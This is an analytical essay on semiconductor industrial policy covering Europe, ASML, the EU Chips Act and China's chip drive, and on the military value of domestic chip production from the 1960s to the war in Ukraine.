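Rapidus is testing whether a latecomer can still license leading-edge technology. It depends on IBM for its 2-nanometre technology, just as its predecessors depended on American licences. IBM sold its own fabs in 2015, so it loses little by helping a new competitor to TSMC and Samsung. The companies that now run leading-edge fabs have no such reason to share their technology.

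## Europe and China: large spending and a persistent gap

Western Europe and China tried much of what Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had tried, including joint research and cheap capital for favoured firms, but neither has a company of its own at the leading edge of chip manufacturing. Europe did gain ASML, whose machines every leading-edge fab needs, and China gained about 40% of the world's legacy chip production and two memory makers that now compete with the established ones.

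### Europe's champions, 1982 to 1996

In 1982 Western Europe made 17% of the world's integrated circuits and bought 20%, while Japan made 30% and the United States 50%, according to OECD figures in Phenomenal World's *The Eurochip* (2023). European firms had only 30% of their home market in 1981, against 62% for American firms. By then several governments had each adopted a national champion, a large company that could count on public orders and research money, such as Siemens in West Germany and Thomson in France. The European Commission wanted the champions to work together, and in 1984 its ESPRIT programme began paying half the cost of joint research on chips, computers and software.

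Twelve large electronics companies largely designed ESPRIT for themselves. Their executives met at company offices, chose possible projects and passed them to the Commission. They were uneasy at wider meetings, where universities would learn what they were working on. The twelve won more than 80% of the first contracts and still received more than half the budget in 1986. The Commission rejected hardly any projects in the first phase and had little control over the money after paying it out. European rules also confined the programme to "precompetitive" research, meaning work too far from a finished product to distort competition.

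Siemens and Philips began the Mega-Project, with German and Dutch public money, to catch up with Japan in memory chips. The project gave priority to one-megabit chips, which other firms were already mass-producing in 1986, so the two companies started well behind on the learning curve. To save time, Siemens bought a one-megabit design from Toshiba.

The next attempt, the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI), ran from 1989 to 1996 and soon lost its main memory makers. Philips was in a severe financial crisis and gave up its share of the memory work. Its memory researchers had also had little contact with the divisions that sold products. IBM and Toshiba invited Siemens to help develop 64-megabit chips, but JESSI's rules did not allow this because they reserved the programme's money for European firms. Siemens left the programme, according to Phenomenal World.

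Phenomenal World mainly blames the influence of the big companies, and contrasts Europe with Taiwan, where public agencies made the strategic decisions. This is only partly convincing, because Japan's VLSI project also went to five established firms, and South Korea's cheap credit went to its largest conglomerates. The exclusion of foreign partners looks at least as important, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had all built their industries on foreign technology. Europe's chip makers also lacked strong customers nearby, since European computer makers were losing ground to American and Japanese ones.

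STMicroelectronics, Infineon (once part of Siemens) and NXP (once part of Philips) all benefited from the programmes and are still important makers of chips for cars and industry. On Bown and Wang's lists, STMicroelectronics was the world's sixth-largest chip firm in 2000 and eighth in 2010, but no European firm was in the top ten in 2020. Infineon spun off its memory business as Qimonda, whose bankruptcy in 2009 ended large-scale DRAM production by European companies.

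### How ASML became indispensable

ASML also came out of Philips, but not out of the memory projects. The Philips research laboratory had built a wafer stepper, a machine that prints a circuit onto a wafer one small area at a time. American and Japanese firms already led the market, and Philips doubted that it could sell the machine profitably. In 1984 it moved the work into a joint venture with ASM International, a small Dutch maker of chip equipment.

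ASML bought most of its parts from specialists, above all lenses from Zeiss in Germany, and built its machines from modules that engineers could replace quickly. Philips was also a founding shareholder of TSMC, which became one of ASML's most important early customers. Dutch government credits and later JESSI money helped ASML through years of losses when Philips had little cash to spare. Public money therefore probably mattered most to ASML's survival in its first decade.

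The United States contributed at least as much as Europe to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing, the technology that made ASML indispensable. In 1997 Intel and other chip makers formed a consortium that paid American government laboratories to develop it. The American government let ASML join in 1999 but kept out Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese rivals. European research programmes paid for work at ASML and Zeiss from about the same time, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC later contributed too. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that was developing the light source. Chip makers first used EUV machines for mass production around 2019, more than 20 years after the consortium began.

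No one has estimated what ASML would have become without subsidies. European public money helped, but officials had intended most of it for making chips, and the U.S. government made the decision that did most to limit competition. Europe does not control its best chokepoint alone, because ASML also depends on American know-how and parts.

### The EU Chips Act and its 20% target

In 2013 the European Commission aimed to reverse the decline in Europe's share of world chip production, which would have meant doubling the value of Europe's output by 2020–2025. European capacity rose by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity in the rest of the world grew faster. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) cites industry estimates that Europe's share of world capacity was 13% in 2010 and will be 8% in 2030. The Commission wrote its next strategy without fully analysing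 why the 2013 one had failed.

The next strategy was the European Chips Act, which the Commission proposed in February 2022, after a chip shortage had cut German car production to 1975 levels. It took effect in September 2023. The Act has three parts:

- **Research:** the EU pays for pilot lines, where companies can test new processes, and for start-ups and a shared design platform.
- **Factories:** governments may subsidise a fab if it is the first of its kind in Europe.
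- **Shortages:** a board of national officials monitors supply and coordinates the response to a crisis.

The European Commission announced €43 billion of mostly public money and expected private companies to match it. The Commission controls only about a tenth of the public money, and it cannot make national governments coordinate the rest.

The Act's overall goal was a 20% share of world production by value in 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022. Officials expected the market to double in that time, so doubling Europe's share would have meant quadrupling its output. The member of the Court who led the audit called the target "essentially aspirational", according to Evertiq's *Europe's semiconductor target appears out of reach* (2025). The auditors concluded that Europe was very unlikely to reach it, and the Commission's own forecast was a share of 11.7%.

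*The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a review for the European Parliament, reports that three years into the Act, the Commission had approved state aid for 11 projects worth more than €32 billion in public and private money. Annual investment was about five times its earlier level, but most of the new plants had not yet started production. A model projects that European capacity will grow by 38% by 2030, but world capacity will grow at a similar rate, which would leave Europe with about 8% of the total.

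The European Commission (2025) gave a much larger figure in its reply to the auditors, saying that the Act had prompted more than €80 billion of investment in chip manufacturing. That sum presumably includes announced plans, which can be cancelled, as well as approved projects. Intel scrapped a planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, for which Germany had promised about €10 billion. TSMC is going ahead with a fab in Dresden, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP as partners. Germany is paying about half the cost of the fab, which will make chips for cars and industry that are well behind the leading edge.

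An official quoted by Science|Business defended the Act by saying that Europe had kept its share of a market that had doubled. This is a fair point, since Europe's share had been falling for 20 years and other governments were also spending heavily. But much of the new capacity is only forecast, so it is too early to credit the Act with stopping the decline. Lotito also criticises the Commission's official evaluation, which covered only about two years and called that limitation "rather marginal". The evaluation showed that the Act's start-up fund had spent its money, but did not compare funded companies with rejected applicants.

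Demand may be a bigger obstacle than supply. The Commission has acknowledged that strategic European industries buy few chips below ten nanometres, often too few to justify a large fab. Only seven industrial chip users replied to its survey. Europe has some advanced production at Intel's plant in Ireland, but that plant serves an American company that sells worldwide.

The Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), it aims to correct the first act's heavy focus on giant factories by giving more support to chip design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. It would also speed up permits and use public purchasing to create demand. Industry ministers debated the proposal on 24 September, and the European Committee of the Regions, which advises on EU laws, adopted its opinion on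 2 December, according to its *Chips Act 2.0*. The Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a final text. Meanwhile, the EU has committed €525 million to chip design companies, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026).

### China before the Big Fund

China has tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s and has looked for foreign partners since the 1980s. In 1990 the government launched Project 908, whose main fab, in Wuxi, took about seven years to begin production, by which time its technology was badly out of date. Project 909 followed in the mid-1990s, centred on a joint venture in Shanghai with Japan's NEC. That fab opened faster and made memory, but it lost heavily when prices collapsed in 2001 and later became a foundry. By contrast, a chip engineer with long experience in the United States and Taiwan founded Semiconductor Manufacturing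 International Corporation (SMIC), now China's largest foundry, in 2000 with private and foreign capital as well as state support.

Goldberg and colleagues find the political scientist John Minnich's explanation for the weak results especially persuasive. He argues that China could not trade access to its market for technology because, until the 2010s, it bought most of its chips to put into products for export. Foreign chip makers could sell to these exporters without sharing technology with a Chinese competitor. In cars and wind turbines, Chinese customers were the final buyers, and China pressed foreign firms much harder to share their technology.

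### The Big Fund and the self-sufficiency targets

China's government changed its approach in 2014 with the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Big Fund), which uses state money to buy shares in chip companies and has a mandate to build a national industry. By one estimate, the first two rounds spent about $47 billion. A third round, now active, adds $47.5 billion. Provinces run their own programmes, and a policy introduced in 2020 exempts the most advanced fabs from corporate income tax for ten years.

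In 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries. Its goal was for China to supply 40% of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. In chips, China fell far short of the 2020 target. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that chips made in China met about 16% of Chinese demand that year, and that Chinese-owned companies supplied only about 6%. The target and the estimates do not measure exactly the same thing, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion.

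China also tried to acquire technology by buying foreign companies. In 2015 the state-backed group Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy Micron, and in 2016 a Chinese fund bid for Aixtron, a German toolmaker. Bown and Wang report that the US government discouraged or blocked these and other deals. Chinese companies had more success hiring experienced engineers from Taiwan and South Korea.

### Are Chinese subsidies exceptional?

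The OECD's 2019 study of 21 large firms between 2014 and 2018 found that SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup received government support worth more than 30% of their annual revenue, as Bown and Wang report. Much of the support for Chinese firms was "below-market equity", meaning the state bought shares and accepted a lower return than private investors would. For example, if the Big Fund put $10 billion into a company that earned 2% a year when private investors would expect 10%, the OECD method would count the missing $800 million as that year's subsidy.

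Goldberg and colleagues object that a fab earns nothing during construction, so a yearly test makes any patient investor look like a subsidiser. They also argue that a fund should be judged on all its investments together, because a few big successes may pay for many failures. These objections would probably reduce the 30% figure but not eliminate it. SMIC had been operating since 2000, long enough for its older fabs to be earning a return.

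The opposing claim, that China is not an outlier for the size of its economy, is based on a comparison by Goldberg and colleagues of announced support relative to GDP, in which South Korea ranked higher. Neither country's figure is robust. South Korea's GDP averaged about $1.5 trillion in the period, so its $51 of support per $1,000 of GDP comes to roughly $77 billion, of which $72 billion is a single package announced in 2021. China's GDP averaged about $12 trillion, so its $42 per $1,000 comes to roughly $500 billion. The Big Fund accounts for less than a tenth of that. Most of the rest is a Chinese research firm's estimate of provincial spending, and Goldberg and colleagues do not know how the firm calculated it or whether it counts some money twice.

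China almost certainly spent more in total than any other country. Whether it also spent more for its size depends on whether spending is compared with GDP or with firms' revenue. Spending as a share of GDP is a reasonable measure of a country's effort. Spending as a share of revenue better measures how far the state has tilted competition, and Chinese firms stand out on it partly because they were small.

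### China's position by segment

The most recent comparison is in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group. CXMT and YMTC are China's leading memory makers. NAND memory keeps its data when the power is off.

| Segment | China's position | Compared with the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC and Huawei produce at 7 nanometres | TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times as large |
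| DRAM | CXMT has over 16% of world capacity, up from 10% in 2024 | Products two to three years behind |
| NAND | YMTC had 13% of the world market in early 2026 | Rivals the largest producers |
| Legacy chips | 40% of world production in 2025, up from 32% in 2023 and about 17% in 2015 | Weaker in high-grade chips for cars and industry |
| Chipmaking tools | Chinese firms supply about a quarter of the home market | Furthest behind in lithography, the printing of circuits |

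China has progressed fastest in areas that do not require the most advanced lithography. SMIC has none of ASML's EUV machines because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. SMIC instead makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, which adds steps and lowers the share of chips that work. This method gets harder with each generation. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a Huawei phone used a newer SMIC process, which was denser than SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre version but still less dense than the 5-nanometre process TSMC had been using since 2020.

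SMIC's gap with TSMC in logic chips has not narrowed. When SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, it was two generations behind TSMC's best process, 7 nanometres. When TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025, the gap was three generations measured from SMIC's 7-nanometre process, or perhaps a little over two if SMIC's newest process counts as an intermediate step.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive state project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed about 13 years to get from its first test machines to mass production. China's engineers should need less time because they know the method works and some of them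 have done it before.

Chinese firms are catching up quickly in other tools. Since mid-2024, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen by about 3% a year, while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year, according to Goujon and colleagues. If those rates held across the whole market, Chinese suppliers would have about half of the market by the end of 2029, but they probably won't hold, because the remaining foreign share includes the machines that are hardest to replace. Naura, which makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography machines, overtook both Tokyo Electron and KLA in sales within China in late 2025.

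### Why the gap has lasted

Weak bargaining power is a good explanation for China's lag in chipmaking before about 2010, but it has become less relevant since. By 2020 electronics makers in China accounted for 34% of the world's demand for chips, and Bown and Wang calculate that China made up about 30% of sales at Intel and Nvidia and half or more at Qualcomm and Texas Instruments. China used this leverage, for instance by fining Qualcomm nearly $1 billion in 2015 and withholding approval for Qualcomm's purchase of NXP in 2018, but it still did not obtain leading-edge manufacturing technology.

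Late entry alone does not prevent catching up. Samsung was also far behind when it began its push into memory in 1983, and South Korea overtook Japan 15 years later. CXMT was founded only in 2016 and is already within two or three years of the DRAM frontier. Lateness probably hurts more in foundry work than in memory, because a computer maker can replace one company's memory chip with another's, while a fabless firm that changes foundry has to rework its design and so tends to stay with its first one. Fabs also cost far more than they did in the 1980s, although that matters less to a government willing to cover losses.

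Being denied foreign technology best explains the pattern since 2019, because China is stuck at the point where other chip makers switched to EUV machines. It explains much less of the earlier record, since SMIC was already two generations behind while it could still buy most foreign tools, before the United States restricted its purchases in 2020. Chinese memory makers also depend heavily on foreign tools, so their progress could slow if governments tighten controls. YMTC is the partial exception, since it reportedly gets more than half its tools from Chinese suppliers.

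China lost some of its spending to waste and corruption. HSMC, a foundry project in Wuhan with nearly $20 billion in planned investment, collapsed without producing chips. Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its debts in 2020, and a court later convicted its former chairman of corruption. In 2022 investigators detained several people who had run the Big Fund. Yet Tsinghua Unigroup was also the parent company of YMTC, one of China's clearest successes. Corruption made China's progress more expensive, but it does not explain why memory advanced and leading-edge logic did not, since the same fund and many of the same officials financed both.

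### Failure or slow success

China fell far short of its own targets, but its progress in memory looks normal or even fast compared with its neighbours' timetables. SMIC's failure to reach the frontier in logic after 26 years is not conclusive either, because TSMC needed about 30 years to overtake Intel's manufacturing process. Unlike SMIC, however, TSMC could buy the best tools throughout, so China's chances in logic depend heavily on whether it can build or obtain an EUV machine that works at scale.

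The legacy figures are the strongest evidence of success, but they measure only where chips are made. IC Insights estimated that foreign-owned companies still made more than half of the chips produced in China in 2020, by value, so part of the 40% probably belongs to them. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have about half of world legacy capacity by the end of the decade and warn that the expansion could push down prices. Cheap chips would help Chinese makers of cars and robots, and any foreign buyers who can get them, but would reduce the profits of the fabs the state has paid for. It is still unknown whether China can keep its share without extra support, because its government has not yet tried to withdraw it.

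## The military record: did making chips win an edge?

A chip industry can lose money for decades and still be worth having if it gives a country's armed forces better weapons than their enemies have. Home production could do this by letting chip engineers work closely with weapon designers, giving the armed forces new chips first, and allowing the government to deny chips to an enemy or check its own for tampering. The United States gained most from close cooperation and early access in the 1960s, when the government was the industry's main customer.

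### Missiles, the Moon and the first market for chips

The American armed forces wanted smaller and more reliable electronics before chips existed. Their radios and radars ran on vacuum tubes, fragile glass devices that often failed. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) cites a 1952 study that found tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Size and weight mattered too, because a lighter guidance computer lets a missile fly farther.

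Two decisions created the first market for integrated circuits. In 1962 NASA announced that its Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer would use them, and soon after, the Air Force chose them for Minuteman II, an intercontinental nuclear missile. Both choices were risky. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major chip maker, had decided against integrated circuits for its new computers. Texas Instruments won a contract that autumn to develop 13 custom circuits for Minuteman, and by 1965 the missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single buyer, according to the Computer History Museum.

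The government did not choose the winning technology in advance. The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for a different way of shrinking electronics, and none of these approaches led to the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby built his first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government money. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) compares the prospect of military orders to a prize, because it led Texas Instruments to invest its own money.

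Published figures for the government's share of early sales differ widely, mostly because they cover different products and years. Slomovic's tables give separate figures for integrated circuits and for all semiconductors, which include single transistors. They count purchases by NASA and other federal agencies as well as by the military.

| Year | Government share of all semiconductor sales | Government share of integrated-circuit sales | Total integrated-circuit sales |
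|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 48% | Not yet on the market | None |
| 1962 | 39% | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | 28% | 85% | $41 million |
| 1965 | 28% | 72% | $79 million |
| 1966 | 27% | 53% | $148 million |
| 1968 | 25% | 37% | $312 million |

Goldberg and colleagues give the 72% figure for 1965, though they attribute it to the military alone. Bown and Wang write that military and space programmes took about half of American integrated circuits in the early 1960s, which looks too low, because the government bought $111 million of the $140 million sold from 1962 to 1965, or 79%. Its share was about half only over the whole period from 1962 to 1968, or for all semiconductors in 1960. A table in Mowery's chapter puts the 1965 share at 55% of the same $79 million, not 72%, so the two counts must differ in which buyers they include in the government.

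All these shares are of dollar sales. The government often paid more per device than private buyers, so it probably bought a smaller share of the chips themselves. Its share of dollar sales fell while its spending rose from $4 million in 1962 to $115 million in 1968, because civilian sales grew much faster.

### How military orders built an industry

Guaranteed orders let firms start lowering their costs through production experience before any civilian customer would pay for their chips. Mowery cites an estimated learning rate of 20% to 30% for these early devices. According to Miller, integrated circuits that sold for $50 in 1962 cost about a dollar a decade later. The government also paid suppliers as work progressed, which gave them cash while they were still learning.

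The US government was willing to buy from new companies. The engineer in charge of the Apollo computer ordered trial chips from several companies and picked Fairchild, then almost unknown, because it delivered on time and charged much less than its competitors. Larger firms sent chips that were late or defective. Western European defence ministries mostly bought from their established suppliers.

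The Pentagon's second-source rule spread know-how between companies. A missile programme that relied on one firm's chip would have stalled if that firm ran into trouble, so the Pentagon required suppliers to find another American company that could make an identical part. The original maker had to hand over its design and enough process knowledge for the copy to work. AT&T, which had invented the transistor and was under antitrust pressure, also licensed its patents cheaply. These arrangements made it hard for any one American firm to keep a lead, but they strengthened the industry as a whole.

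This period is the best evidence that making chips at home can help a military. Missile designers gave chip makers detailed feedback, and no other country could yet supply comparable chips in quantity. But the government was mainly a demanding customer, and Miller sees no industrial policy behind its purchases beyond "a vast budget for building more accurate rockets".

### Why the Pentagon lost its influence

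By the mid-1980s the military bought about 7% of the semiconductors sold in the United States. It had also become a difficult customer, because it wanted chips that could survive extreme heat and radiation, demanded extensive testing and paperwork, and needed the same part for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Chip makers preferred large civilian orders. Mowery writes that by the 1970s, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones, though they tolerated harsher conditions.

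Around 1980, the Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) programme to try to catch up. It planned to spend about $200 million over six years, but the programme took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. The Pentagon paid mainly military contractors, some in partnership with chip makers, to develop two generations of fast chips. It also restricted the chips' commercial use because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. Intel refused to take part, and by 1988 it was preparing a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

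Mowery concludes that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives, while Slomovic reports that the first phase achieved its technical goals. Both can be right, because the military could now get advanced chips made at home but was slow to put them in weapons. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving circuit cards that used the new chips. Managers of weapons programmes did not want to risk their budgets on expensive, untried parts. Congress's audit office had already recommended ways to encourage weapon developers to consider the chips sooner (GAO 1985).

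### From Vietnam to the Gulf War

Chips had their clearest effect on combat through precision weapons, which steer themselves towards a target. Early in the Vietnam War, American fighters carried the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile whose electronics still relied on vacuum tubes. Fewer than one in ten of the Sparrows they fired hit a target, and most of the rest malfunctioned.

The laser-guided bomb was far more successful. An airman shines a laser at the target, and a four-part silicon sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflection. If one part receives more light than the others, circuits move the fins until the light is even again, so the bomb keeps heading for the bright spot. The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam had survived hundreds of attacks before American aircraft brought it down in May 1972, mostly with laser-guided bombs. The bombs needed small, reliable electronics but very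 little computing.

Training also changed results in Vietnam. In 1969 the US Navy opened its Topgun school to teach close air combat. Earlier in the war, Navy pilots had shot down two to three enemy aircraft for each one they lost, and afterwards they shot down about 12. The Air Force flew similar aircraft without such a school, and its ratio barely improved. The number of fights was small and the two services fought in different areas, but better missiles cannot easily explain the difference.

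Over the next two decades the United States put chips throughout its weapons. The F-16 fighter "could not fly, much less engage in combat" without them, according to Heinrich (2002). American planners wanted better weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers of tanks and aircraft. The United States used many of those weapons against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000.

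Less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used were precision weapons, although television pictures of bombs flying into buildings made chips look like the main cause of the coalition's victory. American officials said that F-117 stealth aircraft hit their targets with about 80% of their bombs, but congressional auditors later calculated a rate between 41% and 60%. Even those rates were far better than unguided bombs could achieve against a single building.

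The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that superior technology explained the low losses in the 1991 Gulf War only in combination with Iraqi mistakes. He used computer simulations to vary the conditions of a tank battle in which a smaller American force had destroyed an Iraqi armoured brigade. Simulated American losses rose sharply when the Americans lacked heat-sensing sights, but also when the Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries. The sights depended on infrared detectors as well as chips. If Biddle is right, chips gave well-trained forces a large advantage over an army that made basic errors, but the same weapons would have achieved less against a skilled enemy.

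A lead in chip production contributed less to victory in the 1991 Gulf War than it might appear. Most of the weapons dated from the 1970s and 1980s, so their chips were years behind those in new personal computers. Japan had overtaken the United States in chip sales, but its forces had no comparable weapons because its constitution and politics limited them. The United States used older chips more effectively than anyone else because it had spent 20 years on sensors, satellites, software and exercises. American troops also navigated the desert with satellite receivers, many of which the Pentagon had bought from civilian suppliers.

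### The Soviet Union and the cost of copying

The Soviet bloc's fabs were state-owned and on its own soil, and they favoured military customers. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev approved a national microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, a new town near Moscow. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had spied for the Soviet Union, helped persuade him. Both lost influence after Khrushchev fell in 1964. A commentary in Asia Times (2022) also blames the centre's decline on purges of Jewish staff and a lack of access to Western know-how.

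Alexander Shokin, the Soviet electronics minister, ordered engineers to copy American chips exactly, which seemed efficient because the Americans had already proved that the designs worked. But copying guaranteed a delay, since nobody could start until the original was on sale. Engineers could also work out the circuit from a finished chip, but not the temperatures, timings and chemical purity needed for a good yield.

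Soviet agencies therefore went after the factories' methods as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) relays a CIA warning that they would try harder to acquire complete production processes and equipment for military chips. A later report, enclosed with the CIA's *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, counts several hundred Soviet weapons and other pieces of military equipment that had benefited from Western technology. American officials were pressing for tighter export controls at the time, so they had reason to stress the losses. Even so, the thefts point to a real weakness, because Soviet fabs depended on foreign tools but had no foreign suppliers to install and service them.

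Estimates of the Soviet lag vary with what they measure. The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) put Soviet production about five years, or two chip generations, behind, with factories making 64K memory chips when one-megabit chips were the best on sale. Asia Times gives seven to ten years for the late 1980s, and the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cites Western experts who put the lag in information technology as a whole at five to ten years or more. The practical gap in chips was probably wider than five years, because making a chip cheaply in millions is harder than making it at all.

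Despite the lag, the Soviet Union built nuclear missiles, submarines and air defences that Western planners feared. Its missiles were generally less accurate than the best American ones, but larger warheads partly made up for that. The lag mattered most for conventional precision weapons. In the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that such weapons could soon rival small nuclear ones. In 1983 he told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that American children played with computers while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office.

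Ogarkov's remark was more about using computers than making chips. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* describes problems of this kind, including disputes between ministries, poor maintenance, little feedback from users, and officials' fear that computers might help political opponents. It gives similar reasons for the lag in microelectronics. Soviet chip makers had a guaranteed military customer, as American firms had in 1962, but they had no competitors who could win its orders and hardly any civilian buyers to add volume.

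### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany's chip programme was mostly civilian, since the country's leaders wanted modern electronics for the machine tools they exported, but it shows why domestic fabs could fail. In 1961 officials chose the physicist Werner Hartmann to set up a research institute for integrated circuits in Dresden. *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine 2003) describes how party leaders promised support that did not arrive. At least 13 senior officials were responsible for the institute at various times between 1961 and 1963. Builders left for higher-priority projects, and the institute did not begin developing integrated circuits until 1966. Hartmann lost his job there in 1974.

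In 1977 East Germany's party leadership learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics and declared the field a key technology. It then spent billions of marks on it, while the secret police obtained Western hardware, software and know-how that embargoes barred the country from buying, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Augustine concludes that the money could not make up for the time already lost.

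East Germany's Politburo ordered a one-megabit memory chip in February 1986, and engineers presented one to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988. Some of the engineers had swapped the original for a similar part shortly before the ceremony, according to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*. The Dresden research centre made the chip only in small quantities. According to Marotz (2014), in *On the way to world class*, each would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, which Toshiba had been mass-producing for two years. Toshiba was already developing the four-megabit chip.

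The East German engineers managed to make the chip despite an embargo, but their country could not afford to use it widely. The domestic chip cost 100 times the world price, so putting it in East German machine tools would have made them harder to sell, which defeated the programme's purpose. After East Germany ceased to exist, the skilled engineers it had trained in Dresden helped the city become Germany's main chip-making centre.

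### The fear of depending on Japan

A task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory board whose warning led to Sematech, argued that American forces relied on better technology to win, that this technology relied on electronics, and that electronics relied on chips. It said leadership in chips required high-volume production, which only the commercial market could support. American firms were losing that market to Japan, so the Pentagon, it warned, would soon depend on foreign suppliers for its best chips.

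There was little evidence that the military already depended on foreign chips. The task force called the dependence "modest today" and found it hard to measure in weapons already in service. It estimated that up to "several tens of percent" of the chips in the newest systems were foreign, but this included chips that companies made in the United States and only packaged or tested abroad. The task force also accepted that buying foreign chips was not a critical problem as long as American firms could replace them in time. It worried more that production would move to places where the Soviet Union could easily obtain the technology.

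The weakest part of the task force's argument was its claim that leadership in chips depended on high-volume manufacturing, especially of memory. It warned that American firms might soon be competitive only in small specialty markets, but they recovered without regaining most of the memory market. Much of the manufacturing did move abroad, as the task force predicted, but the US has so far kept its technological leadership.

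*Our Endangered Industrial Base*, an October 1987 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, supported the proposed research institute but argued that the decline of American defence industry went well beyond chips. It said the country had long since lost the factory capacity to expand weapons production quickly in a war.

The Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara used the same fear as a threat. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), written with Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, he claimed that American nuclear missiles could not be accurate without Japanese chips. He wrote that Japan would upset the military balance if it sold its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

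Ishihara exaggerated Japan's leverage. Japan dominated memory chips, but American firms still led in some of the fast, radiation-resistant circuits that satellites and radars needed, largely because the military had paid for them. The Potomac Institute notes that the Pentagon's research agency launched another programme in 1987 for such circuits made from materials other than silicon. IBM and AT&T also made advanced chips for their own use and could have supplied some military needs in an emergency. Japan relied on the United States for its defence and as a market for its exports, so an embargo would have badly hurt Japan.

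Japan never tried to cut off chip supplies to the United States. During the Gulf War, American officials had to ask foreign governments to speed up deliveries of some parts, but the parts came. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and Japan's lead in memory chips passed to South Korea, another American ally. The episode cannot show what a hostile supplier would have done.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

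After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies imposed export controls intended to cut Russia off from advanced chips. Russia's own chip factories in Zelenograd could make only chips that were many generations old. Russian companies had designed more advanced processors but relied on TSMC to make them, and they lost that supply.

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published a study of 27 Russian weapons and other military systems from the battlefield. Its researchers found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. Many were ordinary commercial chips of the sort found in cars and household appliances, which Russian designers had used because they were cheap and worked well.

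The controls hurt Russia at first, but traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Gulf states soon restored the supply. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods important for weapons production, including chips, were only about 10% below their pre-sanctions level. By one estimate, Russia built 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2021 and 420 in 2023. The controls probably still raised prices, caused delays and forced engineers to redesign parts, so Russia might have built more without the controls.

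Ukraine also fought without making its own chips. The Javelin anti-tank missiles that the United States supplied each contain more than 200 semiconductors, according to Miller. Ukrainian workshops built more than a million small drones in 2024, largely from commercial parts, many of them Chinese. Both armies improved their weapons by changing software, radio frequencies and tactics, often within weeks.

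The war therefore shows that an army can fight for years on chips it does not make, if the chips are common and someone will resell them. That access is less secure than it looks, because both sides depended heavily on China, which could have restricted the trade. Armies may also be unable to get AI accelerators this way, if weapons come to need them, because only a few companies make them and sellers can monitor large orders more easily than a box of two-dollar parts.

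### Tampered chips and trusted suppliers

Russia's chips came from countries that were trying to stop the sales, but nobody has shown that a manufacturer altered them. An enemy that controlled a fab might alter its chips. A chip has billions of transistors, and changing a few could create a fault that testers are unlikely to find.

Researchers at the University of Michigan showed in 2016 that a chip can be tampered with during fabrication by adding a tiny circuit to a processor. Each time a nearby wire switched on, the circuit stored a little electric charge, which leaked away in normal use. When a program switched the wire rapidly many times, the charge built up and triggered a change that gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary tests would almost never produce that sequence. No government has publicly confirmed such an attack on a weapon, so the evidence shows only that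 tampering is possible.

Counterfeits are a more familiar problem. In 2012 a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts, and traced most of them to China. Typically, the parts were old chips taken from discarded equipment and relabelled. The military is vulnerable because it keeps using weapons for decades after chip makers have stopped producing the parts. A domestic supplier willing to make old chips in small batches would solve this, but a leading-edge fab would not.

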